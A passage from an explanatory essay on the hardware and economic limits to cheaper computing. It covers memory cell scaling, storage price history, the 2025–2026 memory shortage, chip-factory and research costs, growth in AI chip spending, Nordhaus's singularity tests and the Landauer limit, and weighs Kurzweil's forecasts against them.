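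The gap will probably widen more slowly than that. Without the one-off boost from Tensor Cores and shorter numbers, FP16 speed doubled only about every 1.9 years, and at that rate the gap with bandwidth would grow fivefold in a decade. From the A100 of 2020 to the B200 of 2024, arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold and bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). If that continued, the gap would grow about fourfold in ten years.

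Memory has also improved more slowly than computing speed per dollar. In data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory size per dollar rose by 9.0% a year and bandwidth per dollar by 7.8%, while FP16 speed per dollar rose by 40.8%. At 9.0% a year, memory size per dollar takes eight years to double.

Memory access time, the delay before data start to arrive, has also barely fallen in two decades compared with the growth in capacity. *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* (2024) finds this in a survey of 58 memory-chip datasheets published between 1970 and 2021.

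Some designers avoid the wait by keeping all the data on the processor chip, in memory called SRAM. Groq's processor reads its SRAM at about 80 trillion bytes per second, about 24 times the H100's bandwidth. But SRAM needs six transistors per bit, and its cells have hardly shrunk since the "7 nm" generation. Each Groq chip has only 230 megabytes of SRAM, so the model in the example above would need about 260 chips.

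### Why a DRAM cell is hard to shrink

Most main memory is DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory. Each cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, with a single transistor controlling access to it. To read the bit, the chip connects the capacitor to a long wire that serves hundreds of cells and detects a slight change in the wire's voltage. Reading drains the capacitor, so the chip has to write the bit back. The charge also leaks away by itself, so a current DDR5 chip rewrites its cells every 32 milliseconds, according to Li, Abdurraman and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Memory Specialization*.

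The capacitor must hold enough charge to change the wire's voltage and to last between rewrites despite leakage, and the charge needed stays about the same as cells shrink. *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017) puts the capacitance needed at about 25 femtofarads, which holds roughly 150,000 electrons at one volt.

Manufacturers therefore build the capacitor as a tall, thin cylinder and store the charge along its wall. If they halve the cell's area by cutting the cylinder's diameter to 0.71 of its old value, they must make the cylinder 1.41 times as tall to keep the same wall area. This doubles the ratio of height to width. The 2017 study projected that this ratio would exceed 100 in cells smaller than 20 nanometres.

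The newest DRAM in mass production has reached about 11.3 nanometres, according to *NOVA* (2026), but the smaller size raises resistance and lowers capacitance, which makes the bits harder to read and to keep. Manufacturers can still make smaller cells, but the deep, narrow holes these need are expensive to etch. Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025) find in *The Future of Memory* that each new generation therefore fits more bits on a chip without lowering the cost per bit.

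### What stacking buys

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets around the bandwidth problem. Manufacturers stack up to 16 DRAM chips, connect them vertically and place the stack right beside the processor. The short distances leave room for many more connections. A recent stack delivers about 1.2 trillion bytes per second, according to Dayo and colleagues, while an ordinary DDR5 module delivers about 45 billion, so one stack has the bandwidth of about 27 modules.

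NVIDIA's switch to HBM in 2016 more than doubled the highest bandwidth of its datacenter chips, from 333 to 732 billion bytes per second, but the first HBM chip had only 16 gigabytes of memory, while the previous generation had up to 32. Since then, bandwidth on chips with HBM has grown by about 27% a year, roughly twice as fast as on chips with cheaper graphics memory. FP16 speed still grew more than twice as fast as HBM bandwidth.

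HBM does not make the memory cells cheaper. It uses more than three times as much silicon wafer per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is rising with each generation, according to a Micron executive's remarks summarised by S&P Global (2026). Each chip added to a stack also raises the risk of failure. If each of 16 chips has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, and one failure ruins the stack, only about 85% of stacks work. Li and colleagues expect stacks to reach a limit of about 20 chips because of the cost and difficulty of packaging them.

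### Prices per gigabyte

For decades all three main kinds of storage became cheaper at a tremendous rate. Flash memory, used in phones and solid-state drives, keeps its data without power, as do hard disks, but both are too slow to replace DRAM as a processor's working memory. Typical retail prices per gigabyte, in round figures and dollars of the day, were:

| | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
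| DRAM | $100,000 | $1,000 | $20 | $4 |
| Flash | – | $2,000 | $2 | $0.10 |
| Hard disk | $10,000 | $10 | $0.10 | $0.02 |

AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* finds that DRAM prices fell about tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020, or by half every 18 months. Since 2010 the rate has been closer to tenfold in 14 years, or by half every four years and two months. Even this slower rate gives a fivefold fall in ten years, so Dayo and colleagues slightly overstate the slowdown when they describe the cost per byte as flat for over a decade.

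The decline in disk prices slowed at about the same time. In the table, prices halved every 14 months between 1990 and 2010 and about every four years in the following decade. In late 2011, floods in Thailand shut factories that made a large share of the world's disk drives, and prices jumped. Prices did not resume their fast decline after the factories reopened, so the floods don't explain the longer slowdown.

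The decline in flash prices also slowed in the early 2010s, but by less. Prices halved roughly every year in the 2000s and every two years and four months in the 2010s.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory prices began to rise steeply in late 2025. In South Korea, home of the two largest memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, DRAM prices rose by 15.5% and flash prices by 23.4% in November 2025, according to central bank figures in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Producer prices rise for 3rd consecutive month in November* (2025). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or from about $4 to $24 per gigabyte. At the rate DRAM prices have fallen since 2010, reversing this increase would take more than ten years.

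The immediate cause is demand from AI companies. Korea's semiconductor exports reached $63 billion in November 2026, 265% more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026). Most of the increase came from higher prices. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly five times what it was a year earlier, but the quantity shipped rose by only about 4% in the quarter.

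Manufacturers cannot respond quickly because a new memory factory often takes three to five years to build and ramp up, according to Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected*. They have also moved production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which yields fewer bits per wafer. Samsung and SK Hynix blame the shortage on increasingly complex manufacturing as well as demand, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*.

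The technical limits thus make the shortage worse, though they did not cause it. When cells were getting cheaper with each generation, a manufacturer could get many more bits from the same factory by shrinking the cells, but now it has to build more factories.

Prices may well fall again. DRAM for servers peaked at about $1 per gigabit in 2018, and ordinary prices later fell to 20 to 30 cents. The Bank of Korea lists falling memory prices among the risks to the country's exports, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). Micron expects supply to be "much tighter" in its 2027 and 2028 financial years, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*, but it has a strong incentive to say so because it is selling two years of output in advance.

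While memory remains expensive, it limits the price-performance of whole computers. Deloitte estimates that memory will account for roughly 30% of what the largest cloud companies invest in data centres in 2026. If memory costs stayed the same and everything else became free, a data centre would still cost 30% as much, so a dollar would buy only about 3.3 times as much computing.

### Heat and magnetic grains

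A hard disk stores each bit in a small group of magnetic grains, and the direction in which they are magnetised gives a 0 or a 1. Packing bits more tightly requires smaller grains, but heat can flip a grain that is too small. The average time before this happens is roughly:

*τ* = *τ*₀ e^(*KV*/*kT*)

Here *V* is the grain's volume, *K* measures how strongly the material resists a change of direction, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The constant *τ*₀ is about a billionth of a second. If *KV* is 40 times *kT*, a grain keeps its state for about seven and a half years, but halving its volume reduces that time to half a second.

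A material with a higher *K* would make smaller grains stable again, but writing on them would then take a stronger magnetic field than a recording head made of the best magnetic alloys can supply. This held conventional disks to about a trillion bits per square inch. Heat-assisted recording solves the problem by using a laser to heat a tiny spot to more than 400 °C for about a nanosecond. The head can flip the spot's grains while they are hot, and they become stable once they cool.

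Engineers needed decades to turn the idea into a product. Seagate's first large-scale heat-assisted drives, shipped in 2024, store about 1.7 trillion bits per square inch, or 3 terabytes per platter. That is only about three times the density of drives sold in 2010, so density doubled about every eight years. In 2025 the company demonstrated 6.9 terabytes per platter in the laboratory, which leaves room for slightly more than one more doubling.

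### Layers of flash

Flash stores charge behind insulation, which keeps it in place far longer than a DRAM capacitor can. According to *Architectural Techniques for Improving NAND Flash Memory Reliability* (2018), flash typically retains data for days to years, compared with milliseconds to seconds for DRAM. By the early 2010s, however, manufacturers had shrunk flash cells so far that losing a few electrons could corrupt a bit.

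Flash makers then made the cells larger again and stacked them in layers. The first layered flash chips, in 2013, had 24 layers, and by late 2024 SK Hynix was mass-producing chips with 321. In 2024 Samsung presented a chip that stores about 28 billion bits per square millimetre, about ten times the density of a heat-assisted disk's surface. However, a square millimetre of chip costs far more than one of disk.

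Layering lowered the price of flash because one deep etch forms cells in many layers at once. HBM lacks this advantage because its makers have to finish every chip before stacking it. DRAM makers would like to copy the flash method by laying the capacitors on their sides. *System-Technology Co-Optimization of Bitline Routing and Bonding Pathways in Monolithic 3D DRAM* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a chip with 137 layers and reports a density of 2.6 billion bits per square millimetre, about six times that of a recent flat design. A sixfold gain is only about two and a half doublings, and nobody yet knows what the chips would cost.

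### DNA

DNA is far denser than any of these. Each of its four chemical letters can encode up to two bits. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored about two megabytes in synthetic DNA and recovered them without error. They achieved a density of 215 million gigabytes per gram, about four million times that of a 36-terabyte disk drive.

Price is the obstacle. Making the DNA for those two megabytes cost about $7,000, or $3.5 million per gigabyte. Even if synthesis became a million times cheaper, DNA would cost more than a hundred times as much per gigabyte as a disk, and it would still be useless for feeding a processor because a machine needs hours to read it back. DNA does show that the physical limits on storage are far beyond the limits of disks and flash.

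### Kurzweil's forecasts for memory

Kurzweil used storage as evidence that his law extends beyond transistors. His 2005 book includes the chart *Magnetic Data Storage, Bits per Dollar (Constant 2000 Dollars), Logarithmic Plot*. Disks suited his argument because they had become cheaper even faster than chips without relying on Moore's law. He also reported that DRAM bits per dollar doubled every 18 months. Both trends were real, and storage per dollar is one of the six accelerating series in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. But those series end no later than 2006, and within about five years DRAM and disk prices were both falling much more slowly.

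In the book, Kurzweil also estimated a person's functional memory at 10^13 bits, or 1,250 gigabytes, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2018. He probably meant DRAM, because he described the memory as millions of times faster than the brain's. That much DRAM cost $10,000 at the 2018 peak of about $1 per gigabit, $2,000 to $3,000 at the later low of 20 to 30 cents, and $19,000 at the average price of $1.90 in the third quarter of 2026. Flash and disk reached the forecast price years early, and a 1,250-gigabyte disk cost about $30 in 2018.

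If DRAM prices had kept falling at their earlier rate after 2010, a gigabyte would have cost about two cents by 2025. Before the shortage, it cost around two dollars, a hundred times as much.

Kurzweil's 1999 prediction about disks was more accurate. He expected spinning disks to be on their way out by 2009, except in servers. Laptops switched to flash mostly in the 2010s, so he was right about the direction but several years early. The replacement of disks by flash is the kind of succession his theory describes.

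DRAM has had no such successor in more than fifty years. One candidate, resistive memory, stores a bit as a high or low electrical resistance. Li and colleagues think layered versions could reach ten times the density of the latest HBM, but writing to the cells takes a lot of energy and, with repetition, wears them out. Intel came closest to selling a replacement with Optane, a type of memory that was denser than DRAM and kept its data without power. Optane went on sale in 2017, but it lost money and was never cheap enough to displace DRAM, and Intel gave it up in 2022.

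## The rising cost of factories, research and computing budgets

A new kind of chip has to sell well enough to pay for the development of its successor. Intel's Optane never did, but processors did for half a century. Faster and cheaper chips attracted new buyers, whose money paid for the research and factories that made the next chips faster and cheaper still. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe how this cycle expanded computer use from a few military and space projects to more than two billion personal computers. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and new plants in about a decade.

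The loop can also slow progress. If chips improve more slowly, customers keep their old machines longer, sales stagnate and manufacturers struggle to pay for the next generation. In 2016 Intel's chief executive said people were replacing their PCs every five to six years instead of every four. Americans kept a smartphone for 23 months on average in 2014 and 31 months in 2018. Slower progress only partly explains stagnant sales, because sales also level off once everyone who wants a phone has one.

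### What a factory costs

Thompson and Spanuth cite an industry estimate that a plant for the next generation of chips cost about $7 billion to build and equip in 2017. The cost of a leading plant had been rising by 11% a year for 25 years, mainly because of the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. They also repeat chip makers' quip that Moore's "second law" is that the cost of a plant doubles every four years. That is much faster than 11% a year, at which costs double every 6.6 years. Over 25 years, costs would grow 14-fold at 11% a year and 76-fold if they doubled every four years.

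In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, put the cost of three plants in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. A 2017 estimate for one plant was $7 billion, so the cost per plant doubled about every four years, as in the quip. But the Arizona plants may be larger than the one in the 2017 estimate, and building in Arizona costs more than building in Taiwan.

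Investment per unit of capacity is a fairer basis for comparing plants. *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University, calculates the investment needed for the capacity to process one wafer (the silicon disc from which makers cut chips) a year. It was about $4,600 for the 2004 generation and $16,700 for the 2020 generation. This investment doubled every 8.7 years, so plants have become more expensive partly because they have become bigger.

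Lithography machine prices have risen more steeply. The first machines of the modern type cost around half a million dollars in the late 1970s. The newest ones from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced kind, cost roughly $380 million. Without adjusting for inflation, the price has doubled about every five years, although a modern machine prints far more silicon per hour.

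Chipmakers can absorb higher fixed costs if their sales grow as fast, but between 1996 and 2016 the chip market grew by only 5% a year, while the combined cost of a plant and its manufacturing process rose by 13% a year. Thompson and Spanuth think this gap drove most manufacturers out of leading-edge production. In 2002–2003, 25 companies had a leading-edge plant, and by 2014–2016 only four did. One of the four, GlobalFoundries, later dropped out as well. If the companies had split the market evenly, each remaining company's share would have grown by 14% a year, enough to cover the rising costs. With three companies left, there is little room for further exits to offset rising costs in the same way.

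Thompson and Spanuth project that, if these trends continue, the industry could support only one leading manufacturer by between 2026 and 2032, and that the yearly cost of building one plant per generation would then equal the industry's revenue. They present this as proof that the trends must break, not as a forecast. The date still looks too early. If a plant costs $7 billion and that cost rises by 13% a year, it would not match the revenue of a $343 billion industry growing by 5% a year until about 2070, so the projection must rest on much more than the price of the plant.

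The market has also grown faster than they assumed. In November 2026 alone, South Korea's chip exports were worth nearly a fifth of what the whole industry earned in 2016. High memory prices inflate that figure, but AI companies have clearly given the industry a new source of revenue just as PC and phone sales were levelling off.

### Do transistors still get cheaper?

A more expensive factory can still make cheaper transistors if enough of them fit on each wafer. When density doubles and the price of a wafer stays the same, the cost per transistor halves. When both double, it doesn't change. Khan and Mann estimated what a chip with a fixed number of transistors would cost in each generation:

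| Generation | Start of production | Price of a wafer | Price of the same chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $1,650 | $2,433 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $2,891 | $453 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,988 | $238 |

The chip's price halved every 2.9 years between 2004 and 2011 and every 7.3 years between 2011 and 2018, then stopped falling. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, said at an industry conference in 2023 that the cost per transistor had been flat since the 28 nm generation. By both accounts, the fall in cost that Moore described in 1965 has largely ended, though Shah puts the end earlier. Outsiders can't determine which date is right because manufacturers keep their real costs secret.

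Rising manufacturing costs have not yet stopped AI chips from improving, and their performance per dollar still doubles every 1.7 years. A $17,000 wafer holds about sixty of NVIDIA's H100 processors, so the silicon for each costs less than $300, before allowing for defects. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The rest of the price covers memory, packaging, research and a large profit, so doubling wafer prices would add only about 1% to the cost of the chip. But if transistors no longer get cheaper, further gains have to come from using them better or charging less for them, and those sources are easier to exhaust.

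### Eighteen times as many researchers

Research has become more expensive too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as follows:

research productivity = growth rate of transistors per chip ÷ effective number of researchers

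The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling every two years. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers behind this growth by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so an expensive laboratory counts as extra researchers. That number rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

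An 18-fold increase over some 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the last. This suggests that if the industry stopped expanding its research, each doubling would take about 14% longer than the one before, and after five doublings the doubling time would be nearly twice as long. In the equation d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*a*, applied to transistor counts, *a* would be about 0.8 for a fixed research staff, which is too low for exponential growth.

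Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on how an idea's effect is measured. Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, then researchers became about 64,000 times more productive over the same period, because a chip gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. Both assumptions fit the same exponential curve, so the data can't show which is right. The critics also point out that the original study measures medical ideas in years of life saved rather than percentages.

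"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" doesn't show that ideas in the ordinary sense are running out. Bloom and colleagues concede in the paper that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" But percentage growth is the right measure for a forecast that depends on continued doubling, and by that measure the research effort required has risen 18-fold.

Guzey and colleagues also argue that a study of mechanical gears or vacuum tubes would probably have found falling research productivity too, and would have missed the transistor. This objection is closer to Kurzweil's view. Bloom himself said in an interview that individual fields obviously slow down and that the question is whether enough new ones appear. The 18-fold figure therefore describes the cost of continuing with one technology. It doesn't rule out a cheaper successor, but the industry has to keep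 paying the rising cost until one arrives.

AI might also supply the extra researchers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. That is far faster than an 18-fold increase in research effort over four decades. However, chip research is slower than software research because engineers have to test a new process on real wafers, which take around three months to pass through an advanced plant. AI can help engineers choose better experiments, but adding more agents can't shorten that wait.

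### When customers leave the general-purpose chip

Thompson and Spanuth's main argument is about the market for CPUs, which have to run every kind of program. A chip designed for one kind can run it much faster, but designing and making one involves a fixed cost, which was about $80 million for the latest manufacturing process in 2018. The speed advantage was also short-lived while CPUs were improving quickly. At an improvement of 48% a year, the rate at the height of Moore's law, CPUs caught up with a chip twice as fast in less than two years. At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, they needed nine years.

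Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many specialised chips someone would have to build before the investment paid off:

| Speed advantage over a CPU | CPUs improve 48% a year | CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

A slowdown in CPUs drives away customers who would once have waited for the next model. This leaves less money for improving CPUs, which slows progress further and gives more customers a reason to leave. Users remain in what Thompson and Spanuth call the "slow lane" because their programs gain little from specialized hardware, or because they are too few or too poorly coordinated to pay for a chip of their own.

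The argument explains well why users moved to specialised chips, but it is harder to tell how much their move slowed CPU improvement, because the end of Dennard scaling had already slowed it before most of them left. Specialised chips also come from the same factories as CPUs, and the calculation assumes that both can use the latest manufacturing process. So although NVIDIA's customers no longer pay for Intel's next design, they still help to pay for TSMC's next plant.

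Splitting the market does little direct harm to Kurzweil's forecast, because the neural networks it relies on run on the faster-improving chips. But the market for those chips now depends on relatively few customers. If AI companies cut their spending, there might be no other buyers willing to pay today's prices for the next generation.

### How long budgets can keep growing

Total computing power can grow faster than price-performance only while spending on it rises. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar is growing 1.49-fold. Spending must therefore be growing about 1.68-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49), which accounts for more than half of the growth in computing power on a logarithmic scale.

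According to Epoch AI's sales estimates, spending on the chips it tracks was about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025 in constant dollars, with the 2025 figure 63% higher than the year before. These totals are approximate. *AI Chip Sales* explains that they are calculated by multiplying units sold by a typical price and have no error margins. They also exclude networking equipment and data centre construction.

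A simple extrapolation, which Epoch does not make, shows how soon this must end. World output was roughly $117 trillion in 2025, about 585 times the $200 billion that buyers spent on AI chips. At 1.68-fold growth, the time needed to close that gap is:

years = ln 585 ÷ ln 1.68 ≈ 12

Spending on AI chips would then equal today's world output in about 2037. Reaching that level would take between ten and sixteen years if performance per dollar grows at a rate within Epoch's 90% interval, 36% to 66% a year. Buyers will stop increasing their spending at this pace long before then, so the earlier milestones are more informative. Spending would pass 1% of today's world output after about three and a half years and 10% after eight.

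Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, at perhaps 3% a year, the computing power sold grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year instead of 2.5. It then doubles about every nineteen months instead of every nine. Kurzweil's trend could continue, because it concerns only how much computing a dollar buys. But sales also pay for research, and Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that progress slows unless research keeps expanding. In Kurzweil's own model, too, progress accelerates only if resources grow.

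Growth has slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but this slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips. Individual companies are still expanding much faster than the market. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

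### Could AI enlarge the economy fast enough?

The extrapolation compares future spending with today's economy, but AI might make the economy much larger. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examines whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. In the richest countries, output per person has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but world growth has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years. For most of that time, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could do people's work might restore it, because higher output would pay for more AI workers.

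Even if the economy grew by 30% a year starting now, spending on AI chips would equal its entire output in about 25 years at the present rate of spending growth. To keep chip spending at a constant share of output, the economy would have to grow by 68% a year.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), Nordhaus looked for signs that such an acceleration had begun. He defined a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year and argued that the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If the price of information halves relative to other inputs, firms with an elasticity of 1.25 use 2.4 times as much of it relative to those inputs, and its share of their spending rises. With an elasticity of 0.75, they use only 1.7 times as much, and its share falls.

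If the elasticity stays below 1, computing becomes so cheap that further improvement hardly matters, and growth depends on whatever remains scarce. Nordhaus found this pattern when he compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Categories with falling prices tended to take a slightly smaller share of people's budgets, but the effect on growth was only about −0.1% a year. Even if consumers did shift their spending towards information, growth could rise only to the rate of the fastest-growing sector.

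Production is different because information can help to make more machines. In Nordhaus's model, output grows at the rate:

*g*(*Y*) = *α*[*g*(*A*) + *g*(*K*)] + (1 − *α*)*g*(*L*)

Here *g* is the growth rate, *K* is capital, *A* its productivity, *L* labour and *α* the share of income that goes to capital. With an elasticity above 1, *α* rises towards 1 as capital improves, and labour stops limiting growth. Each machine then produces more output, some of which goes into building more machines, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially and output follows a double exponential. In an example with an elasticity of 1.25, capital that improves by 10% a year and a fixed amount of labour, growth accelerates sharply after about 70 years. Wages also rise sharply, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

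The model makes predictions that economists can check long before growth takes off. Nordhaus (2021) published the study in a revised form, and *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises its six tests. With figures from the 2017 draft where it has them, the results for the United States are:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No: it slowed after 1970 |
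| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000; it would reach 80% around 2100 |
| Capital becomes much cheaper | No: outside computing, its price falls slowly |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio fell slightly |
| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Yes, but it would take more than a century to dominate |
| Wage growth speeds up | No: it slowed |

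The 2017 draft replaces the tests on capital prices and wages with two others. One is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Nordhaus's estimates for 1948–2014 range from 0.66 to 1.12, depending on the statistical method, so the most important number in the model could be above or below 1. For information-processing equipment, the elasticity was 1.57 for 1929–2015 but 0.71 after 2000.

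The other test is whether official statistics are missing a boom. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics record, the industries that use them, such as airlines, would show an unexplained surge in productivity. Nordhaus found no general surge. He also estimated that underestimating improvements in consumer technology by 10% a year would lower measured annual growth by only 0.025 percentage points, but this is an arithmetic error. The products make up 2.5% of the economy, so the correct figure is 0.25 points, a quarter of measured productivity growth since 2000. A constant error of that size would still not hide an acceleration.

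### What newer data show

Productivity growth had not sped up by 2024. The official US productivity index for nonfarm businesses, which *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses to calibrate its model, rose from 100 in 2017 to 106.8 in 2024. That is just under 1% a year, about the same as Nordhaus found for 2000–2014. According to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), there is still little direct evidence that AI raises productivity growth or capital's share of income. The paper also cites an estimate that the first Industrial Revolution raised England's productivity growth from about 2% to 5% per decade. That was a large increase by historical standards, but the resulting rate is tiny compared with 68% a year.

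By contrast, spending on AI chips has risen each year since 2023, as Nordhaus's model requires, while the price of a given amount of computing has fallen quickly. If the fall in price were the only cause, Epoch's growth rates would imply an elasticity of about 2.3. That is surely too high, because companies also bought more chips as AI models became more useful and in the hope of future profits. Still, Nordhaus's finding that demand for computers had become inelastic after 2000 no longer holds for AI chips.

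His tests may also fail to detect a change until it is well under way. As Nordhaus points out, reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. An elasticity measured while aircraft still needed a pilot is a poor guide to what happens once they don't. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) builds a similar idea into a model in which production generates data, and the data make machines better at each task. In the model, even if capital and labour are hard to substitute at first, machines eventually become good enough to replace people, and output reaches infinity at a finite date.

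In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that the evidence contradicts four of Nordhaus's six predictions. He notes that other models of a singularity are possible and asks for one that fits the data better. *Data-Driven Automation* shows that runaway growth is possible under different assumptions, but this is not evidence that such growth has started.

*Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) proposes a more direct test, based on whether AI makes a dollar's worth of capital more productive. In 75 years of American data, electrification, automation, computers and the internet all made capital cheaper, but none had this effect. If AI does, the change should appear in national accounts within about 13 years of large-scale use, the typical lifetime of capital. If spending on AI chips kept growing at its present rate, it would exceed today's world output within that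 time, so investors will have to decide whether to keep raising their budgets well before the result is known.

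## The energy cost of processing a bit

Computers also cost money to run, so the price of electricity limits how cheap computing can get. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates this cost for NVIDIA's H100. The chip sold for $30,000 in 2023, and running it at its full 700 watts for five years costs about $3,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips became free and electricity stayed at that price, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. Any further saving would have to come from chips that do more work with each joule of energy. Kurzweil's chart would not show this limit, because it counts only the price of the machine.

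### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its old value was, so that the old value can't be recovered from the memory.

Imagine a memory that consists of a box with one gas molecule inside. The molecule is in the left half for a 0 and in the right half for a 1, and a partition keeps it there. To erase the bit, someone removes the partition and pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule is certain to be on the left. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, which produces a pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *V* is the volume, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant. Halving the volume against this pressure takes work:

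work = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V*, from *V*/2 to *V* = *kT* ln 2

The molecule's own energy depends only on the temperature, which hasn't changed, so all the work leaves the box as heat.

The same minimum applies to any memory whose two states are equally stable, because of the second law of thermodynamics. A system that could be in any of *N* equally likely states has an entropy of *k* ln *N*. Erasing a bit reduces two possible states to one, which lowers the memory's entropy by *k* ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature *T* that takes *kT* ln 2 of heat. Frank, in *Physical Limits of Computing*, describes this as a matter of bookkeeping: the information in a physical system can move elsewhere, but it can't disappear. He gives the cost as 9.57 × 10^−24 joules per bit for each degree above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees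 above it, the Landauer limit is therefore:

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

### Erasing bits in the laboratory

The heat released by erasing one bit near the Landauer limit is too small to measure directly, so experimenters track a tiny particle and calculate the work done on it from its path and the forces they apply. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, used a microscopic particle that could sit in either of two energy wells. As they took longer over each erasure, the average heat levelled off at the limit. But the review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) notes that the first experiment of this kind did not erase the bit completely, because the team could not fully control the shape of the wells.

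In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer solved that problem by using a computer to create the wells. They tracked a fluorescent bead 200 nanometres wide in water with a camera, and every 10 milliseconds the computer adjusted the voltages that pushed the bead. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, tilted the wells to one side, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. They found that very slow erasures took 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT* of work. The predicted value is *kT* ln 2, or about 0.69 *kT*.

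They also repeated the procedure without the tilt. The bead then ended up in either well at random, so there were still two possible states, and the energy used fell to 0.05 *kT*. This control is the most convincing part of the experiment because it shows that the energy use comes from the erasure and not from moving the barrier. The 2019 review *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* cites a similar experiment with electric charge, in which moving charge through a resistor used much less than *kT* ln 2 when no information was lost.

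The limit applies to the average. Some erasures in the bead experiment took less work than *kT* ln 2, and a few drew energy from the water. The average can also fall below the limit if the wells differ in size, as *Erasure without work in an asymmetric, double-well potential* (2016) demonstrated. Moving the bead from a small well to a large one resembles letting a gas expand, which gives back some of the work. The saving would not last in a computer, which would have to supply the saved energy when it next wrote a bit into the small well.

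Erasing a bit faster also takes more energy. According to Jun and colleagues' fitted curve, a 15-second erasure uses about three times the Landauer limit, while a 150-second erasure uses 20% more than the limit.

The bead is no use as computer memory, but a recent device is closer to one. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, moved a vortex, a tiny whirl of current, back and forth between two resting places in a superconducting film. At 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, a cycle used as little energy as four times the Landauer limit for that temperature. The team only simulated erasure, which came within ten times the limit. Cooling doesn't avoid the room-temperature limit, because even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules to move one joule of heat from 4.2 degrees to room temperature. Including the refrigerator's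 energy brings the total for the best cycle back to four times the room-temperature limit.

### Where a chip's energy goes

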